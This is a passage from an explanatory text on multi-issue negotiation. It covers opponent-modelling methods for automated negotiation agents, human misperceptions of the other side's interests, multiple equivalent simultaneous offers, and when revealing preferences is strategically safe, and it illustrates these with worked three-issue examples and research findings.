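| (1, 0, 0) | 87.5 | 80 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 50 | 50 |
| (0, 1, 1) | 12.5 | 20 |

A proposes (1, 0, 0). If A had picked the tied offer most similar to B's last one, weighting all issues equally in the comparison, it would have proposed (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which is worth 30 less to B.

The option scores are cruder than the weights. B would get 25 from half of issue 3, but the method scores that half as zero because B has never proposed it. In the middle row of the table, this error happens to cancel the errors on the other two issues.

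A would also have chosen (1, 0, 0) if it had assumed that B weights all the issues equally, because that offer leaves B two of the three issues. Counting changes A's choice when B's priorities are lopsided. Suppose B had the weights 70, 20 and 10 from an earlier example, and kept all of issue 1 while conceding on the others. Once issue 1 had more than half of the points, A would switch to (0, 1, 1), the best of the three offers for this B.

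Another version, the N.A.S.H. model, treats B's first offer as containing B's favourite option on every issue, and gives more weight to the issues on which B keeps proposing that option. *Rethinking Frequency Opponent Modeling in Automated Negotiation*, by Tunalı, Aydoğan and Sanchez-Anguix, estimates the weights by comparing successive batches of offers instead of single offers. In a long negotiation, one brief departure from B's usual position hardly changes the frequencies in a batch. Bagga and colleagues use this method.

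### Keeping several possible profiles in mind

Frequency counts don't reflect how much each offer is worth to B. Suppose B's four offers had been (0, 0, 0), (0, 0.5, 0), (0, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0), which are worth 100, 85, 75 and 70 to it. B is conceding steadily but happens never to move on issue 1, the issue it cares about least. The issues get 4, 1 and 2 points, so A estimates B's weight on issue 1 at 57. A also estimates that B would get 64 from (0, 1, 1), 43 from (1, 0, 0) and 17 from (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). A therefore proposes (0, 1, 1), which is actually the worst of the three for B.

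The Bayesian method uses the evidence that A missed here. In the version by Hindriks and Tykhonov (2008), in *Opponent Modelling in Automated Multi-Issue Negotiation Using Bayesian Learning*, the program starts with a list of possible preference profiles and a probability for each. A profile contains a ranking of the issues and a shape for the scores on each issue, which may rise steadily, fall steadily or peak somewhere in between. The program turns a ranking into weights with the formula

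weight = 2 × rank / (n × (n + 1))

where n is the number of issues and the least important issue has rank 1. With three issues the weights are about 17, 33 and 50.

To learn from an offer, the program needs some idea of what the offer is worth to B. It assumes that B opens with its favourite package and then concedes at a roughly known rate, which Hindriks and Tykhonov set at 5% of the scale per offer. A profile gains probability if it gives B's offer about the value that this pattern predicts. The program multiplies each profile's probability by

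exp(−(u − u′)² / (2σ²))

and then rescales all the probabilities so that they sum to 1. Here u is the offer's utility under the profile, u′ is the utility predicted by the concession pattern, and σ expresses how unsure the program is about that pattern. With a small σ the program learns quickly, but it also makes larger mistakes if B concedes in some other way.

Suppose A knows that B wants a larger share of every issue, and is uncertain only about how B ranks the issues. A gives the six possible rankings equal probability, assumes that B concedes 10 points per offer, and sets σ to 10. B's first offer gives A no information about B's priorities, because it is worth 100 points to B under every ranking. If B concedes as assumed, the next three offers will be worth 90, 80 and 70 points to B.

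| Weights on issues 1, 2, 3 | Value to B of its second, third and fourth offers | Probability after four offers |
|---|---|---|
| 17, 33, 50 | 83, 75, 67 | 36% |
| 50, 33, 17 | 83, 92, 67 | 21% |
| 50, 17, 33 | 92, 83, 83 | 21% |
| 33, 17, 50 | 92, 75, 83 | 19% |
| 17, 50, 33 | 75, 83, 50 | 2% |
| 33, 50, 17 | 75, 92, 50 | 1% |

The fourth offer gives up all of issue 2. If issue 2 were B's top priority, that offer would be worth only 50 to B, far below the predicted 70, so the last two rankings become very unlikely. The true ranking is now the most likely, although A is still far from certain of it. A estimates what its own offers are worth to B by averaging over all six rankings. It expects (1, 0, 0) to be worth 66 to B, the even split 50, and (0, 1, 1) 34, so it correctly chooses (1, 0, 0).

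The method can fail badly when B does not concede as assumed. Suppose B opens with (0, 0, 0) and then proposes (0.5, 0, 0) three times. Each repeat is worth 90 to B, but A expects B to have come down to 80 and then 70. A can explain the repeats only by supposing that half of issue 1 is a large sacrifice for B. Issue 1 is in fact B's least important issue, but the probability A assigns to this falls from 33% to 8%. A frequency count of the same offers correctly ranks issue 1 last, with 3 points against 4 for each of the others.

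The list of profiles also limits what the program can learn. With three issues, the top-ranked issue has exactly half the weight in every profile, so the program could never identify (0, 1, 1) as best for B, even if B's weights were 70, 20 and 10.

The list also grows quickly. Ten issues with ten possible shapes each give 10! × 10^10 profiles, or about 3.6 × 10^16. Hindriks and Tykhonov's faster version learns each weight and each shape separately, using its current best estimates for everything else. With ten possible values for each weight, it needs only 200 probabilities. It can also represent a weight of 70, because it no longer derives the weights from a ranking.

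### From the estimate to an offer

The simplest rule is to propose the tied offer with the highest estimated utility for B. Hindriks and Tykhonov's agent does this within a narrow band around its target, and concedes only when no offer in the band is better for B than its last one.

Baarslag and colleagues describe another rule, choosing from the n offers that the model ranks highest. The top offer is the best choice if the model is right, but an agent with a wrong model may keep proposing the same bad offer. In the second sequence of B's offers, the frequency model ranked (0, 1, 1) first and (1, 0, 0) second. An agent that always proposed its top choice would offer (0, 1, 1) until the model changed. An agent that picked at random between the top two would probably propose (1, 0, 0) within a few rounds. B would accept this offer because it is worth 80 to B, which is already asking for only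 70.

When the model is good, choosing at random among the top n offers can give B less than the top offer would. In the first sequence, the top two were (1, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), so a random choice between them would give B 30 less half the time. It seems sensible to start with a large n, when the model has little evidence, and reduce it as the evidence accumulates. Baarslag and colleagues used only the top offer in their experiments to bring out the differences between models.

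Both rules keep A's own utility at its target, give or take the width of the band, so a bad model cannot directly cost A much. The agent that Renting and colleagues tuned for its tournament win follows a riskier rule. In one of its settings, it proposes the offer with the highest value of

F × own utility + (1 − F) × estimated utility for the opponent

where F falls as the deadline approaches. If A used this rule with B's true weights, it would propose (1, 1, 0) when F was 0.6 and (1, 0, 0) when F was 0.4. Its own utility would drop from 80 to 50 in one move. That gives B 30 more if the model is right, but if the model is wrong A may be paying for a gain that B does not receive.

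### When the model's estimate rises and the other side loses

A can check its offers only against the model, so it cannot see the model's errors directly. Suppose A had already proposed (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) before the second sequence misled it. When A switches to (0, 1, 1), its estimate of B's utility rises from 17 to 64, while B's true utility falls from 50 to 20. To A, the switch looks generous and B's refusal looks stubborn.

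If A concedes at the same time, both sides can lose. Suppose A lowers its target to 40. Two offers give it exactly that, (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 1, 0.5). The first is worth 75 to B and the second 45, but the misled model estimates their values to B as 36 and 74, so A proposes the second. Compared with the even split, A has lost 10 and B has lost 5. Hindriks and Tykhonov call such moves unfortunate steps, meaning offers worse for both sides than an earlier one. In their test on a labour dispute with ten issues and about seven million possible offers, a Bayesian agent with no prior knowledge of the issues took some large unfortunate steps.

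A can partly check the model by using it to value B's own offers. In the second sequence, the frequency model values them at 100, 93, 81 and 93, as if B had taken back most of its earlier concessions in the last round. B may have hardened its position, but if the model shows many such reversals by a negotiator who seems to be conceding, it is probably wrong. A could then fall back on equal weights, which here would have led it to choose (1, 0, 0).

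### How much a model adds

Tykhonov (2010), in *Designing Generic and Efficient Negotiation Strategies*, argues that an agent needs knowledge of its opponent to come close to the Pareto frontier. Early results supported this. Hindriks and Tykhonov tested three kinds of seller against the same buyer in the four-issue service negotiation that Faratin, Sierra and Jennings had used. The Bayesian seller got 0.83 and the buyer 0.76. A seller that chose offers by similarity got 0.78 and the buyer 0.77, while one that conceded without considering the buyer's preferences got 0.64 and the buyer 0.56. The Bayesian model improved on similarity, but most of its gain over the third seller came from making trade-offs at all.

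Baarslag and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 17,920 negotiations. They took an agent that lowers its target over time and chooses among roughly tied offers, and changed only its opponent model. The agent came in four versions that conceded at different speeds. It faced eight opponents in seven scenarios, which had between 27 and 188,160 possible offers. The table gives results from negotiations with a three-minute deadline, with each party's utility scaled from 0 to 1.

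| Opponent model | Agent's own utility | Distance from the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge | 0.7285 | 0.0007 |
| HardHeaded frequency model | 0.7260 | 0.0017 |
| IAMhaggler Bayesian model | 0.7178 | 0.0069 |
| No model | 0.7125 | 0.0059 |
| Hindriks and Tykhonov's faster Bayesian model | 0.7077 | 0.0071 |

The best learned model raised the agent's own utility by 0.0135, or about 2%. This was 84% of what perfect knowledge of the other side's preferences would have added, so a better model could not have gained much more. The best model also cut the average distance from the frontier by about 70%. But three of the study's six learned models, the two Bayesian models and a slow frequency model called Smith, left agreements further from the frontier than using no model did.

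Smith's model did poorly mainly because it took so long to update that its agent made about a third fewer offers than the agent with no model. When the researchers limited the number of rounds instead of the time, Smith's model became the best of the six and raised the agent's utility by about 0.015. The Bayesian models still did worse than the frequency models in these tests, so slowness alone cannot explain the difference. Baarslag and colleagues think frequency models do better partly because they assume less about how the opponent concedes. Against an opponent that chose its offers at random, the frequency models raised the agent's utility by up to 0.039, while both Bayesian models lowered it.

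The gains varied widely around these averages, depending on the scenario and the opponent. Perfect knowledge added only 0.001 in the three smallest scenarios, but 0.041 in the largest, a travel negotiation. Models also helped more when the typical offer was far from the frontier. The HardHeaded model added 0.05 against Gahboninho, a tough competition agent, but almost nothing against several others.

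The large number of offers probably explains much of why the average gain is small. Agents with no model exchanged more than 7,000 rounds of offers per negotiation. An agent that makes thousands of offers in a small scenario will propose nearly everything near its target, including the offers its opponent likes best, and the opponent can accept one of those. Hindriks and Tykhonov say a negotiation typically lasts 5 to 30 moves. With so few moves, choosing the right offer early should matter more, but the agent also has much less evidence to learn from.

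### Doing well without a model

The MiCRO strategy takes this further. It works down its own ranking of the offers and makes a new one only when its opponent has made at least as many different offers as it has. Suppose A and B both use it. Neither accepts any of the other's first seven offers. By the ninth at the latest, a third of the way through the 27 possible offers, one of them proposes (1, 0.5, 0) and the other accepts. Both get 65 and the agreement is efficient, although neither has tried to estimate what the other cares about.

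Dave de Jonge introduced MiCRO in *An Analysis of the Linear Bilateral ANAC Domains* (2022) to test whether the competition's standard scenarios were too easy. MiCRO finished ninth of 19 in the 2022 competition and second in 2023. Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues have since extended it to three parties. Their version makes a new offer only if both of the others have made at least as many different offers as it has, and it counts accepting an offer as making one. In ten scenarios from the 2015 competition, they compared it with three past winners.

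| Agent | Average utility (out of 100) | Negotiations ending in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| MiCRO | 81.4 | 92.6% |
| AgreeableAgent2018 | 80.5 | 98.3% |
| PonPoko | 79.6 | 89.6% |
| Atlas3 | 75.8 | 99.0% |

MiCRO's small lead over AgreeableAgent2018 could be due to chance, and whether MiCRO is the best choice depends on the other parties' strategies. When all three parties used MiCRO, each averaged 83.7, and none could have gained by switching to another of the four strategies. But a party facing one MiCRO agent and one PonPoko agent did worst with MiCRO, averaging 63.

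Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues conclude that the competition needs harder scenarios to tell sophisticated strategies apart. The results also weaken Tykhonov's claim that efficient agreements require knowledge of the opponent, because two parties with enough time can find such agreements by going through their offers in order. This doesn't work when there are ten billion possible offers, because the agents could never get through a useful part of the list. It also doesn't suit people, who may lose patience after a dozen proposals. A model of the opponent is therefore most useful when there are many possible offers and the parties can exchange only a few.

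### What people assume about each other

People also form opponent models, and they often start from a bad one called the fixed-pie assumption. This is the belief that the other side's interests are exactly opposed to one's own, so that it cares most about the same issues. If A believed this about B, its three tied offers would all seem equally good for B, and A would have no reason to prefer one. If A were completely certain, it would, in Bayesian terms, put all its probability on this one profile, and no offer from B could change its mind.

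In *Social Perception in Negotiation* (1990), Leigh Thompson and the psychologist Reid Hastie gave pairs of negotiators private payoffs for each option and asked them to estimate the other side's payoffs. About two-thirds began by assuming that their interests were completely opposed. Many learned something in the first few minutes, but others still held the assumption at the end. Pairs with more accurate estimates early on tended to reach higher joint gains. Accurate estimates may not have caused all of the difference, since people who judge others well may also negotiate well in other ways.

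Experiments that change how people negotiate give better evidence of cause. In *Information Exchange in Negotiation* (1991), Thompson told some negotiators to ask about the other side's priorities and others to reveal their own. Both instructions improved the negotiators' estimates and raised joint gains, even when only one member of a pair had received them. Those who revealed their priorities did not do worse than their counterparts. In *Unfixing the Fixed Pie* (2000), De Dreu, Koole and Steinel told some negotiators that they would have to explain afterwards how they made their decisions. These negotiators revised the fixed-pie assumption more than others did and reached better joint outcomes, which suggests that people keep the assumption partly because they don't think hard about the evidence.

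Software agents benefit from disclosure too. *An agent architecture for multi-attribute negotiation using incomplete preference information* (Jonker, Robu and Treur, 2007) describes agents for car sales that could reveal any amount of information about their preferences and guess each other's undisclosed preferences from the offers made. With some disclosure and some guessing, the agents reached agreements on or close to the Pareto frontier. In the three-issue example, A could ask B whether it would rather have all of issue 1 or all of issues 2 and 3. A truthful answer would be enough for A to choose among its three tied offers.

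## Offering several equal packages at once

B may not want to tell A whether it would rather have issue 1 or issues 2 and 3. A can find out by proposing both (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1) and asking B to choose. B keeps issues 2 and 3 under the first package and issue 1 under the second. A gets 50 either way. Negotiation researchers call packages like these multiple equivalent simultaneous offers, or MESOs.

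In an older version of the idea, a negotiator makes the offers one after another. According to *Multi-issue offers strategy and joint gains in negotiations* (Yao, Brett and colleagues, 2021), Pruitt and Lewis described this version in 1975, after watching negotiators try various packages at one level of profit before moving to a lower one. One clear advantage of making the offers together is that B cannot accept (0, 1, 1) before seeing (1, 0, 0).

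### Building the set

Program on Negotiation's *How to Use MESOs in Business Negotiations* describes a procedure recommended by Victoria Medvec and Adam Galinsky, two of the researchers who have studied MESOs:

1. Weight the issues and score the options on each.
2. Build three packages with roughly the same total score.
3. Present them together, explain that there are many ways to put the deal together, and ask which works best.
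4. If the other side likes none of them, ask which comes closest, and make clear that the answer is not binding.

Medvec and Galinsky also advise making every package in the first set better for the proposer than the deal they hope to reach, partly because the set reveals information about the proposer's priorities. *The Power and Peril of First Offers in Negotiations*, a meta-analysis of 90 studies, supports opening high, reporting a strong correlation between the size of the first offer and the value of the final agreement (r = 0.62). But ambitious first offers also lead to more impasses and leave recipients less satisfied.

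The second step is easy to get wrong. In Program on Negotiation's *The Negotiator's Dilemma*, a hiring manager prepares three packages for a candidate:

| Package | Salary | Remote days a week | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $100,000 | 1 | 3 years |
| Second | $95,000 | 1 | 2 years |
| Third | $90,000 | 2 | 1 year |

The manager supposedly values all three packages equally, and her top priority is to limit remote work. Going from the first package to the second, she gives up a year of the contract and saves $5,000. Going from the second to the third, she gives up another year and allows a second remote day, and again saves $5,000. If she values both years equally, the extra remote day makes no difference to her, which is odd given that priority.

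The Program on Negotiation's *The Value of Making Several Offers in Business Negotiations* describes a software company that offered clients a product for $1 million with payment in 30 days, the same product for $1.5 million with payment in 120 days, or an enhanced version for $1.35 million with payment in 30 days. The company would value the first two equally only if waiting the extra 90 days cost it $500,000. Its profits rose after it adopted this approach, but perhaps partly because some packages were worth more to it than others.

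A proposer can more easily construct packages it values equally when it cares only about a single total. *Alternating-Offer Bargaining with Incomplete Information* mentions talks over pension reform between three Ontario universities and their employees from 2016 to 2018. The universities cared only about the total actuarial cost, so they valued any two plans with the same cost equally. They were unsure how the employees would compare, for example, a larger spousal benefit with earlier retirement.

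### What a choice reveals

Suppose B says that it prefers (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 1), but doesn't accept it yet. A learns that B's weight on issue 1 is no larger than its weights on issues 2 and 3 combined, so B's weight on issue 1 is at most 50. B's weights could still be 20, 30 and 50, or 40, 35 and 25, or 10, 70 and 20, and all six rankings of the issues remain possible. If A had considered every combination of weights equally likely, B's choice would rule out only a quarter of them.

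Adding the even split to the set would not help, because it is worth 50 to B whatever B's weights are, and one of the other two packages is always worth at least that much. If B chose the even split anyway, A would learn that B's satisfaction probably does not rise in proportion to its share.

A second set of exact ties from the 27 offers would not help either. Apart from 50, six utility levels each have two offers that tie for A. The offers in each pair differ only by a swap of half of issue 1 for half of each of issues 2 and 3, so B would face the same comparison again. To learn more with fixed options, A has to use near ties, such as (1, 0, 0) and (0.5, 1, 0), which are worth 50 and 55 to A.

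If the issues are divisible, A can design a better second set. By the ratio rule, B's favourite among the packages worth 50 to A never needs to split more than one issue. Only four packages worth 50 to A split one issue or none. The last column shows how often each would be B's favourite if all combinations of weights were equally likely.

| Package worth 50 to A | B's utility | How often it is B's favourite |
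|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 80 | 50% |
| (0.4, 1, 0) | 62 | 21% |
| (0, 1, 1) | 20 | 16% |
| (0.6, 0, 1) | 38 | 13% |

B has already turned down (0, 1, 1), so A offers the other three packages, and B again prefers (1, 0, 0). A now knows that B's weights on issues 2 and 3 are at least 0.6 and 0.4 times its weight on issue 1, respectively. Half of all the combinations of weights still fit, and so do all six rankings of the issues. But A no longer needs the ranking, because it knows that (1, 0, 0) is the best package for B among all those worth 50 to A, including the ones A never proposed. If A later lowers its target to 40, it should take less of issue 1 and propose (0.8, 0, 0).

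For a target above 50, A would also have to find out whether to take issue 2 or issue 3 next. It could offer (1, 0.5, 0) and (1, 0, 0.75), each worth 65 to it.

Choices are also easy to misread. In the hiring example, the candidate likes the second package best but says that the salary is too low. Program on Negotiation concludes that he is flexible about remote work and the length of the contract, and cares more about salary. But the first package pays $5,000 more than the second and otherwise differs only in its longer contract, so his choice implies that avoiding the third year is worth at least $5,000 to him. His preference for the second package over the third does suggest some flexibility, since another year off the contract and a second remote day are together worth no more than $5,000 to him. The manager can't tell how much each is worth, because the third package changes both. She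 would learn more from packages that each trade salary against one other issue.

All of this assumes that B names the package it likes best. If its choice settles the deal, B has no reason to misstate its preference. If bargaining will continue, B might claim to prefer the even split, then later present a move to (1, 0, 0) as a concession and ask for something in return. More broadly, Pratt and Zeckhauser (1992) found in *Multidimensional Bargains and the Desirability of Ex Post Inefficiency* that when parties have private preferences over several issues, getting them to reveal those preferences honestly generally means accepting some inefficient outcomes.

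### Why the set needs an efficient package

B can choose only from the packages A offers. If A offers (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1, 1), B will take the even split and get 50, although (1, 0, 0) would have given it 80 without leaving A worse off. Of the seven levels at which A's offers tie, only 25, 50 and 65 include an efficient offer. At the other four, such as 60, all of A's tied offers are inefficient.

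A set of packages that A values exactly equally needs only one efficient package, because no other package in the set can then be better for B. If one were, it would be a Pareto improvement on the efficient package. A can't tell which packages are efficient without knowing B's weights, but it can choose a set that is certain to contain one. The four packages in the table above form such a set, as long as B puts some weight on every issue.

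*A Theory of Efficient Negotiations* (Jackson, Sonnenschein and Xing, 2016) shows how much a choice of packages can achieve when one side pays the other. In its example, Alice has four rugs that she might sell to Bob. She values two at 8 and two at nothing, while Bob values two at 10 and two at 2. Both know that each of the four possible pairs of values occurs exactly once, but neither knows what a particular rug is worth to the other. The efficient deal is for Bob to buy every rug except the one worth 8 to Alice and 2 to him. Alice therefore knows that she should sell the two rugs worth nothing to her and one of the two she values at 8, but she doesn't know which one.

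She can offer Bob either group of three for 15, and she gains 7 whichever he takes. One group is worth 22 to Bob and the other 14, so he picks the first and also gains 7. If she offered only one group at that price, there would be an even chance that he would refuse it.

In the full model, the proposer names a price for every possible group of rugs, and the other side either picks one or responds with its own list of prices. Jackson and colleagues find that every equilibrium of this game is efficient, but that no equilibrium is efficient if the parties bargain over each rug separately. With separate bargaining, Alice could be sure of immediately selling both rugs she doesn't want only if she charged no more than 2 for each. She would rather ask for more, sell the one Bob values at 10, and sell the other later. The efficiency result requires both parties to know the total gain available, though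 not how to achieve it. The published version, *Negotiations with Multidimensional Uncertainty and the Efficiency of Integrated Deals* (Jackson, Sonnenschein and colleagues, 2025), adds laboratory experiments and extends the analysis to cases in which the parties know the total only roughly or not at all.

### Experiments with people

The main experimental evidence on MESOs comes from Leonardelli, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Multiple Equivalent Simultaneous Offers (MESOs) Reduce the Negotiator Dilemma*. Six experiments compared negotiators who opened with several equivalent packages to those who opened with one. Those who offered several got better outcomes for themselves and achieved higher joint gains with their counterparts, who also saw them as more cooperative.

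Monash Business School's *The art of the deal* describes one of the experiments, a class exercise in which 82 MBA students formed 41 pairs and negotiated the sale of a television show. The licence fee mattered most, followed by the number of times each episode could run and the financing terms. The students could also include a second show and an adjustment for advertising revenue. Agreement was reached by 38 pairs, which is a fairly small number for comparing two ways of opening.

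Leonardelli and his co-authors give different explanations for the two economic results. They attribute the proposer's advantage to recipients seeing a choice of packages as a more sincere attempt to reach agreement. According to the Program on Negotiation, recipients then made less aggressive counteroffers and ended up with slightly less than recipients of a single offer. The extra joint gains therefore went to the proposers, and the result was not a Pareto improvement over a single opening offer.

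Joint gains are higher because a set of packages is more likely to include a good starting point for the recipient. In the three-issue example, B can expect 50 if A picks one of its three tied offers at random, and 70 if A picks two at random and lets B choose. If A offers all three, B gets 80.

The evidence that MESOs increase joint gains is weaker than the evidence that they benefit the proposer. Yao and colleagues describe the 2019 paper's effects on joint gains as largely mixed across studies. Program on Negotiation's *MESO Negotiation Strategies and Negotiation Techniques* (2012) reports four studies in which MESOs helped negotiators create and claim value. This is not independent confirmation, because three of the researchers also worked on the 2019 paper.

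There is more evidence on package offers in general. Yao and colleagues combined 42 samples totaling 1,728 pairs of negotiators. Pairs that made more multi-issue offers tended to have higher joint gains (r = 0.31), while pairs that made more single-issue offers tended to have lower ones (r = −0.23). Among MBA students, the correlation for multi-issue offers was only 0.09 and not statistically significant, though that figure comes from just seven samples. These correlations may arise because better negotiators make more package offers. They also include packages offered one at a time, so they don't isolate the effect of presenting several together.

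In another study, of 96 senior managers in China, Yao and colleagues found that managers with little trust in others made more offers covering several issues. Those who made such offers and tended to look at a situation as a whole understood the other side's priorities better and reached higher joint gains. A negotiator who offers a choice of packages therefore still has to work out the other side's priorities from its response.

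Offering a choice may not always make the proposer seem more trustworthy. In *The Cherry-Picking Trap*, Ali, Mihm and Siga (2026) model a proposer who knows which policies are feasible and a responder who may be unable to judge them. The responder worries that the proposer has picked whatever suits itself best. In their example, a responder who can never judge the proposals accepts a single one only if at most three policies are feasible. If the proposer has to present two, the responder accepts when up to six are feasible.

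The effect reverses when the responder has a one-in-four chance of being able to judge the policies and there are eight or more feasible policies. Requiring two options then lowers the acceptance rate from about a third to about a quarter. The proposer can include one policy that an informed responder would accept and one that mainly benefits the proposer, and an uninformed responder can't tell which is which. MESOs avoid part of this problem because the proposer values the offers equally, but the recipient may not know this.

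### How many packages to offer

In the 2019 experiments, two packages worked about as well as three. Medvec and Galinsky advise against offering more than three at a time, because too many options could overwhelm the other side.

If all combinations of weights are equally likely, a set containing only (1, 0, 0) from the table of four packages has a 50% chance of including B's favourite. Adding (0.4, 1, 0) raises the chance to 71%, adding (0, 1, 1) raises it to about 88%, and adding the fourth package makes it certain, so each package adds less than the one before. With ten issues, a set that is certain to include B's favourite would be far too long for a person to read, but software can compare longer lists, and the agents designed by Lai, Sycara and Li already make several offers in each round.

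### When the other side combines the best parts

B may also treat the packages as a list of separate concessions. If A offers (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1), B can point out that A was willing to give up issues 2 and 3 in the first package and issue 1 in the second, and ask for all three. A would then get (0, 0, 0), which is worth nothing to A.

A can limit the damage by offering packages that are closer together. If B combines the terms it likes best from (1, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the result is (0.5, 0, 0), which is worth 25 to A. A would learn just as much about B's weight on issue 1 from B's choice between these two packages. But the difference in value to B is only 30, compared with 60 for the original pair, so B is more likely to choose the wrong package if it is unsure of its own preferences.

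Medvec and Galinsky recommend answering such a request with three new packages that respond to the other side's priorities and keep the proposer's total the same. Suppose A has offered (1, 0, 0) and (0.4, 1, 0), and B asks for (0.4, 0, 0), which is worth only 20 to A. A could keep its first two packages on the table and add (0.6, 0, 1), which gives B all of issue 2 and some of issue 1 in return for issue 3. This package is also worth 50 to A. B values it at 38, less than half of its value for (1, 0, 0), so B can see that the share of issue 1 it would gain is worth less to it than issue 3.

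A can also replace one package at a time. In Program on Negotiation's *Put More on the Table*, Medvec and Galinsky describe a consultant who offers a client three packages that all require payment in advance. When the client objects, the consultant replaces one of them with a package that allows 90 more days to pay but has a higher price or includes less service. The client then has to decide whether paying later is worth the worse terms.

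## Strategic reasons for and against giving the other side more

Out of kindness, some people would choose the tied offer that is best for the other side, since they lose nothing by doing so. For a party that cares only about its own result, the obvious reason to choose that offer is that the other side is more likely to accept an offer that is worth more to them.

Suppose A doesn't know B's reservation value and thinks it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. B accepts any offer worth at least that much. A's three tied offers are worth 80, 50 and 20 to B, so B accepts them with probabilities of 80%, 50% and 20%. A gets 50 from an agreement and 0 otherwise, so its expected utility is 40 from (1, 0, 0), 25 from the even split and 10 from (0, 1, 1).

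B may also accept a better offer sooner. Suppose B starts by demanding 100 and lowers its demand by 5 each round, and each round of delay reduces the deal's value to A by 5%. B accepts (1, 0, 0) after four rounds and the even split after ten. Allowing for the delay, the first deal is worth 40.7 to A and the second is worth 29.9.

### Who gets the gain

The objection is that A may be giving away points it could have kept. Moving from the even split to (1, 0, 0) raises the joint gain from 100 to 130, and all 30 extra points go to B. A could have proposed (1, 0.5, 0) instead, which gives each party 15 more than the even split, or (1, 1, 0), which gives A 80 and leaves B with the same 50. If A is sure that B will accept anything worth 50, A gives up 30 points by proposing (1, 0, 0) rather than (1, 1, 0).

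This is a good argument against a target of 50, but it gives A no reason to choose a different offer at that target, because how much to demand and which offer to make are separate decisions. The figures in the table are for divisible issues and the same uncertainty about B's reservation value as before.

| A's target | B's favourite at that target | A's expected utility | Another offer worth the same to A | A's expected utility |
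|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | (1, 0, 0) | 40 | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 25 |
| 65 | (1, 0.5, 0) | 42.25 | (0.5, 1, 0.5) | 22.75 |
| 80 | (1, 1, 0) | 40 | (0.6, 1, 1) | 6.4 |

Whatever target A sets for itself, it does best by choosing the offer B likes most among those worth that much to A. The best target is 65, though this depends on what A believes about B. Here A's expected utility is the Nash product divided by 100, so a selfish A picks Nash's solution. If A were sure that B would accept an offer worth 50 to B, it should demand 80 for itself.

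Demanding too much can also reduce efficiency. This happened in a laboratory market studied in *Experimental Evidence on Covert Bargaining Markets* (Comola and Fafchamps, 2025), where some players bargained too hard for a larger share of a surplus whose size they didn't know. Not everyone prioritizes equal shares. *Efficiency Versus Equality in Bargaining* (Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen, 2018) found that pairs avoided an equal split when it was inefficient, and that many passed over an efficient equal split for an unequal one with a larger total.

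A proposer who has offered (1, 0, 0) will find it hard to ask for 65 afterwards. It therefore makes sense for A to start with a high target and lower it in steps, each time proposing the offer B likes best among those worth the same to A.

### The negotiator's dilemma

To find B's favourite, A needs to know something about B's priorities, and B may worry about how A will use the information. Suppose each party can be open about its weights or guard them. If both guard them, they split every issue evenly. If both are open, they agree on (1, 0.5, 0). If only one is open, the other uses what it learns to take the whole gain over the even split.

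| | B is open | B is guarded |
|---|---|---|
| A is open | A 65, B 65 | A 50, B 80 |
| A is guarded | A 80, B 50 | A 50, B 50 |

When B is open, A gets 80 by being guarded and 65 by being open. When B is guarded, A gets 50 either way. A therefore never does worse by being guarded and sometimes does better. The same is true for B, but if both are guarded, their joint gain is 30 points lower than if both are open.

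David Lax and James Sebenius called this tension between creating value and claiming it the negotiator's dilemma. In their version, a party that is open with a guarded counterpart does worse than if both had been guarded. That can't happen in the table, because A holds firmly to its target and refuses anything worth less than 50. A may still be tempted to hide its weights in the hope of getting 80.

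Guarded parties may also bluff. Pratt and Zeckhauser describe a negotiator who knows that the other side badly wants an item and pretends to want it too, to get more in return for conceding it. The negotiator risks ending up with that item instead of one they really wanted.

A party that is too good at claiming value can also discourage the other from helping to create it. In the model by Chang and colleagues, a party with more bargaining power gets a larger share of the surplus, which gives the other less reason to join the search for a better solution beforehand. Beyond some point, extra power lowers the stronger party's own payoff. When the two are very unequal, paying the weaker party to take part can help both. Chang and colleagues say such payments are rare in practice, a notable exception being those for attending timeshare sales meetings.

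### What tied offers give away

A also reveals how it weights the issues when it makes several offers that it values equally. If B learns that (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1) are equally good for A, it can infer that issue 1 is worth as much to A as issues 2 and 3 together, which makes it half of A's total weight. If A adds (0.4, 1, 0), B can work out that issue 2 is worth 60% as much as issue 1, and so that A's weights are 50, 30 and 20. In general, B can work out all the weights from as many tied offers as there are issues, provided that each comparison adds new information.

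Revealing its weights doesn't necessarily hurt A. Suppose B knows that A's reservation value is 25. If B doesn't know A's weights, the best package it can propose that A is certain to accept gives A a quarter of every issue and leaves B with 75. If B does know them, it can propose (0.5, 0, 0), which is also worth 25 to A but leaves B with 90. B gains 15 from knowing the weights, and A loses nothing. A is hurt by B knowing its reservation value, which a set of tied offers doesn't reveal, although the offers do show that A would accept 50.

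However, knowing A's weights also helps B bluff. Once B knows how much A wants issue 1, B can claim to want it badly too and ask for a lot in return for conceding it.

### When B can safely tell the truth

Whether B gains from such a claim depends on how A uses it. Suppose A sets its target at 50 and then asks B for its weights, promising to propose whichever of its three tied offers looks best for B. If B tells the truth, A proposes the offer that is best for B. If B lies, A proposes either that offer or another of the three, which can't be better for B. B therefore has nothing to gain by lying, whatever its weights are.

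This argument holds only if B's answer does not change the list of offers, A uses the answer only to pick B's favourite, and A does not use it against B later.

Now suppose A lets B's answer influence its target as well. A takes the weights B reports and proposes the offer with the highest Nash product among all 27. The table compares the two procedures.

| Weights B reports | A's proposal using the Nash product | A's utility | B's true utility | B's true utility if A's target is fixed at 50 |
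|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 30, 50 (the truth) | (1, 0.5, 0) | 65 | 65 | 80 |
| 40, 30, 30 | (1, 0, 0) | 50 | 80 | 80 |
| 60, 30, 10 | (0, 1, 1) | 50 | 20 | 20 |

If B exaggerates how much issue 1 matters to it, A may think B sacrifices more by giving up that issue than it really does. A then gives up all of issue 2 instead of half, which moves 15 points from A to B. But if B exaggerates too much, A concludes that B wants issue 1 more than everything else and gives it to B. B then gets 20 points, 45 fewer than if it had told the truth.

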